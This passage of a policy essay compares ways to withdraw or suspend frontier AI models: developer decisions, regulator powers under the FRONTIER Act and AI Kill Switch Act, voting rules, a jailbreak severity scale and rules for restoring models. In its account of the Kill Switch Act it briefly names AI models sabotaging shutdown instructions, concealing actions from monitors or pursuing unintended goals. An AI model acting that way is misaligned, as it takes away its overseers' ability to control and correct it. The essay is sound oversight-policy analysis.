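A good rollback option lowers the chance of harm needed to justify withdrawing a model, whoever makes the decision. If an earlier version does nearly the same job, *c* might be 1 instead of 10, and a 1% chance of harm would justify going back to it. The threshold also falls when the possible harm is very large. If *h* is 10,000 and *c* is 10, a chance of one in a thousand is enough, so the main question becomes whether anyone has good grounds for estimating the harm that high.

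### Four designs

#### The developer decides

Developers now make most withdrawal decisions themselves, and O'Brien and colleagues try to improve this arrangement. Its main advantage is speed, because a developer can act on a suspicion without proving anything to a regulator or a court. The developer can also choose a small correction instead of a shutdown.

The main objection is that the developer's threshold for withdrawing a model is too high. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a withdrawal can damage a company's reputation, finances and legal position, and that a company which pulls a model as a precaution may fall behind less careful competitors. They recommend that developers, regulators and standards bodies agree on common procedures. This could make developers less afraid to be the first to withdraw a model, but it would not make them care about harm that falls on other people.

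#### A regulator decides under a statute

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, models the blocking power he wants on the regulation of aircraft, and would also let the US government reverse a release. Anthropic (2026) set out options for this power in its Advanced AI Framework. Under one of them, an agency could act only if it found one of four violations:

- the developer had not completed and published the required risk reports and evaluations;
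- the outside evaluator was not independent or not qualified;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the model's safeguards.

The catastrophes involve biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, or automated research that makes the other three more likely. The agency could seek fines or a ban on further releases. In extreme cases, it could also seek restrictions on a model already in use.

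The best argument for a statute is that the government already controls releases without one. Dean Ball, the main author of the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan, said the administration's approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret", according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The Center for American Progress argues that the administration's supposedly voluntary measures amount to a licensing system. With a statute, developers would at least know the rules and have somewhere to appeal.

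Amodei mentions a common objection to regulation, that officials often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs well. Anthropic's option addresses this by barring the agency from relying on its own assessment of risk. That also protects companies from political favouritism, but it could leave the agency unable to respond to a new fault. Developers would have to report serious incidents within 15 days, but an incident report is not one of the four grounds for action. If somebody found a dangerous jailbreak a week after a favourable evaluation, the agency might have to wait for a new assessment before acting.

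Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance. The framework partly answers this charge by exempting smaller developers, but a company just above the exemption threshold would still feel the cost of compliance more than Anthropic would.

#### The bills in Congress

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The threshold is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as waiting in committee.

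The AI Kill Switch Act would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who could act only after an incident. It would count as an incident if a model sabotaged an instruction to shut down, concealed its actions from a monitor, or pursued a goal nobody had intended, even if no one was hurt. The last criterion is broad enough to cover an ordinary coding agent that does its task the wrong way. However, the bill excludes incidents during structured testing. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* points out that the event that helped prompt the bill happened during an internal evaluation at OpenAI, so it might not count.

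Neither bill would help much with everyday faults. A note-taking program that left allergies out of patients' notes at ten hospitals would probably fall outside both bills, at least until many people had died.

The FRONTIER Act would also have affected the government's order against two Claude models in June 2026. It would be the only law under which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so an export-control order on that ground would be unenforceable. The government could still give a different reason, such as keeping the model from foreign intelligence services, and a court would have to decide whether that was the real reason.

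Other proposals are less detailed. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, create a power to block unsafe models and override state AI laws. On 18 November California's governor recommended an authority to order immediate shutdowns in an emergency. The next day three House members outlined the SAFE AI Act, which would create emergency powers over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that the published summaries do not specify what evidence would meet either standard. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) similarly argues that proposals for kill switches in general leave unclear who would use them, what they would shut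 off and when that would be justified.

#### Any party may suspend the model for a short time

Developers, hosts and deployers can already suspend whatever they control. A stronger power would let any of them, or a regulator, stop a model everywhere for perhaps three days while the others examined the evidence. None of the bills goes that far. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, with a provisional order that the Secretary of Commerce could issue before making a full finding.

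This design would catch faults that the developer had dismissed, and the time limit would limit the harm from a false alarm. But people who wouldn't suffer that harm may suspend a model too readily. Some hosts also sell their own models, so they would profit from suspending a competitor's. Short suspensions could become a long one if the same party kept renewing them. The FRONTIER Act guards against this by barring a second provisional order unless the facts are materially different.

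#### Several parties must agree

Another option in Anthropic's framework would require the agency to ask a court for a remedy instead of imposing one itself. If the agency relied on a finding of catastrophic risk, the assessor who found the danger, the agency and the judge would all have to agree. No single official could then punish a company out of dislike, which Anthropic has reason to worry about after its dispute with the Pentagon.

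The drawback is that any of the three can prevent a withdrawal, and their delays add up. Anthropic suggests fast-tracked lawsuits, or temporary measures that end after a set period unless a court upholds them. The FRONTIER Act avoids the problem by requiring the Secretary of Commerce to consult the official responsible for AI security, but not to get that official's consent.

### How many should have to agree?

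Another invented example compares the last two designs. Three parties watch a model and judge it independently. Each recognises 60% of real faults and raises a false alarm in 2% of cases where the model is sound. If any one of them can stop the model, a real fault goes uncaught only when all three miss it. The chance of that is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, so they catch 93.6% of real faults. If all three must agree to stop the model, they catch 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%.

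The last two columns assume 1,000 suspected faults, of which 50 are real.

| Who must call for withdrawal | Real faults caught | Sound models withdrawn | Caught, out of 50 | False withdrawals, out of 950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 93.6% | 5.9% | 47 | 56 |
| Any two | 64.8% | 0.12% | 32 | 1 |
| All three | 21.6% | 0.0008% | 11 | 0 |

The one-party rule may still be the best of the three, even though more than half of the withdrawals under it are false alarms. With the earlier figures of 100 for harm and 10 for withdrawal, missing a real fault adds a loss of 90 a day, while a false withdrawal adds 10 a day. If both kinds of mistake last equally long, letting any one party act leads to the smallest loss. But if false withdrawals last more than about 2.4 times as long as missed faults, requiring two parties leads to a smaller loss. The one-party rule therefore needs a quick review of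 each withdrawal, so that false ones are short.

#### When everybody reads the same report

The percentages in the table assume that the three parties judge independently, which they rarely do. An outside evaluator and a regulator may both rely on the developer's test results. If those results do not reveal a fault, all three parties miss it. If all three simply copy one judgment, every voting rule catches 60% of real faults and withdraws 2% of sound models, the same rates as one party deciding alone.

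Partial overlap also does a lot of damage. If the parties share one judgment in half of all cases and judge independently in the rest, the one-party rule catches 76.8% of real faults instead of 93.6%. Under unanimity, the share of sound models withdrawn rises from 0.0008% to about 1%, because one misleading report can persuade every party at once.

A second or third decision-maker is therefore useful mainly if it has its own evidence. Anthropic's framework would give outside evaluators access to the developer's most capable models and its unredacted reports. The AI Kill Switch Act would let officials issue subpoenas and inspect a company's premises to check that it had obeyed an order. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, grants no investigative powers, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. Developers would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, but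 the Secretary would not have to act on the reports. Only the licensed organisations that check the roughly five largest developers would have to refer dangers to the government.

Employees are another source of independent evidence. Anthropic's framework would protect those who report safety risks in good faith. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the FRONTIER Act dropped the whistleblower protections that were in an earlier draft, although it would let any member of the public report an incident. An update to the bill in November would reportedly guarantee the licensed organisations access inside developers, which could supply some of the missing evidence.

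### Would severity classes help?

Anthropic and the government disagreed in June 2026 partly because they had no common measure of how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria:

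- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The total gives a minimum level, which assessors may raise but not lower. For example, they might raise it if a fix would take a long time. A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0 whatever its other scores.

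Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have scored highly if it had let a model find the flaw when no other tool could, but it would score zero now because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

The jailbreak that Amazon reported would probably have scored low on capability gain. Officials might have disputed Anthropic's comparison with weaker models, but the disagreement would have been about a particular score, which both sides could have checked by repeating the comparison.

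The scale has a weakness in how it measures capability gain. If four companies release models that are equally good at hacking, a jailbreak of any one of them adds little to what the other three already offer. Each jailbreak could get a low score even though attackers are much better off than they were before the four releases. The scale also covers only cyberattacks, so it can't be used to judge a model that flatters its users or gives bad medical advice.

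Anthropic has promised to start on preliminary fixes immediately after confirming the most serious kind of jailbreak, and to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. It has not said which severity level would make it suspend a model, so the severity scale is not yet a rule for withdrawal. The FDA's recall classes don't determine whether a product is recalled either, because the agency assigns them after a recall has begun.

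Severity classes would speed up withdrawal more if each had an agreed consequence. For the highest class, a law might let one official suspend a model immediately. For a class in the middle, the developer might have a few days to fix the fault while the model stayed in use. Someone other than the developer would need to confirm the rating, because a company that expects to lose money from a CJS-4 has a reason to prefer a CJS-3.

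### Time limits and the way back

The two House bills have very different rules for what happens after an order. The FRONTIER Act details come from the July text.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| How the developer can object | Apply for a hearing within 10 days; the Secretary decides within 30 days of the application | Petition within 48 hours; the Secretary decides within five days |
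| When the order ends | After 45 days if provisional; after 90 days if final, unless the Secretary makes a new finding | No fixed date |
| What would get it lifted | The order must state the criteria | No criteria required |
| When a court can review it | After a final order, apart from constitutional claims | On a petition within 60 days of the order |
| Maximum civil penalty for disobeying | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day |

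The AI Kill Switch Act gives developers a faster but weaker answer. If officials do not reply within five days, the developer's petition fails and the order stays in force. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order lapses if officials do nothing, so they have to keep justifying it. But a provisional order could keep a sound model offline for 45 days before a court could ordinarily look at the evidence. Fable 5 was unavailable for less than half that time.

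A better rule might combine the five-day answer with automatic expiry of suspensions, but a faulty model could then return because an agency was short of staff. To reduce that risk, the rule could let suspensions last longer for the most severe class and require a quick decision on everything else.

#### What should it take to restore a model?

The same decision rule applies to restoring a model. If a model should be withdrawn when the chance of a real fault rises above 10%, it should be restored once that chance falls below 10%. A regulator with a threshold of 1% would keep it offline until the chance fell below 1%. Getting from 10% to 1% could take far longer than the original decision to withdraw the model, because it is hard to prove that a fault is absent.

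The FRONTIER Act would address part of this problem well by requiring every order to state the criteria for lifting it and, if the developer could remove the danger, to describe how. A developer could then start work on the first day instead of spending two weeks finding out what officials wanted. The Secretary would have to lift the order once the developer had met the criteria, and would have 14 days to answer any request to lift it. At a hearing on a provisional order, the government would have to show that it had adequate evidence.

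The Secretary could also restore access in stages, by limiting an order to certain users or uses and lifting it for some before others. A hospital with its own safeguards might get the model back first. Each stage would provide evidence about whether the repair worked, if someone was checking for the old fault.

Investigators need the withdrawn version of a model as well as its replacement. The AI Kill Switch Act would make a company preserve the model's weights and usage records after an order. Investigators could then test whether the fault was real, which would help show how often withdrawals are mistaken.

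### Protecting those who withdraw in good faith

A developer that withdraws a model early may face claims from customers whose products stopped working. Protection from such claims would reduce the developer's loss from withdrawing the model. In the invented example, a reduction from 8 to 2 would be enough to make the developer withdraw it at the right time.

The bills offer little of this. The FRONTIER Act would shield licensed verification organisations from most lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed, but this shield protects an evaluator who missed a danger. The AI Kill Switch Act would require officials to consider good faith and voluntary disclosure when setting a fine. Anthropic's framework says that complying with federal rules should not by itself give a developer immunity under state law.

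A narrower protection could cover only losses caused by the interruption, and only if the developer had recorded its evidence, told its customers and the regulator promptly, and agreed to a review within days. It would not excuse the original fault, so people harmed before the withdrawal could still sue. Similarly, the Fast Track programme for consumer products spares companies an official finding of hazard if they recall a product quickly.

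Some companies would abuse even this arrangement. A developer that wanted to retire an expensive model or escape an awkward contract could claim it was withdrawing the model for safety. The review would have to examine the evidence the developer had at the time, because the model would turn out to be safe whether the alarm was an honest mistake or an invention.
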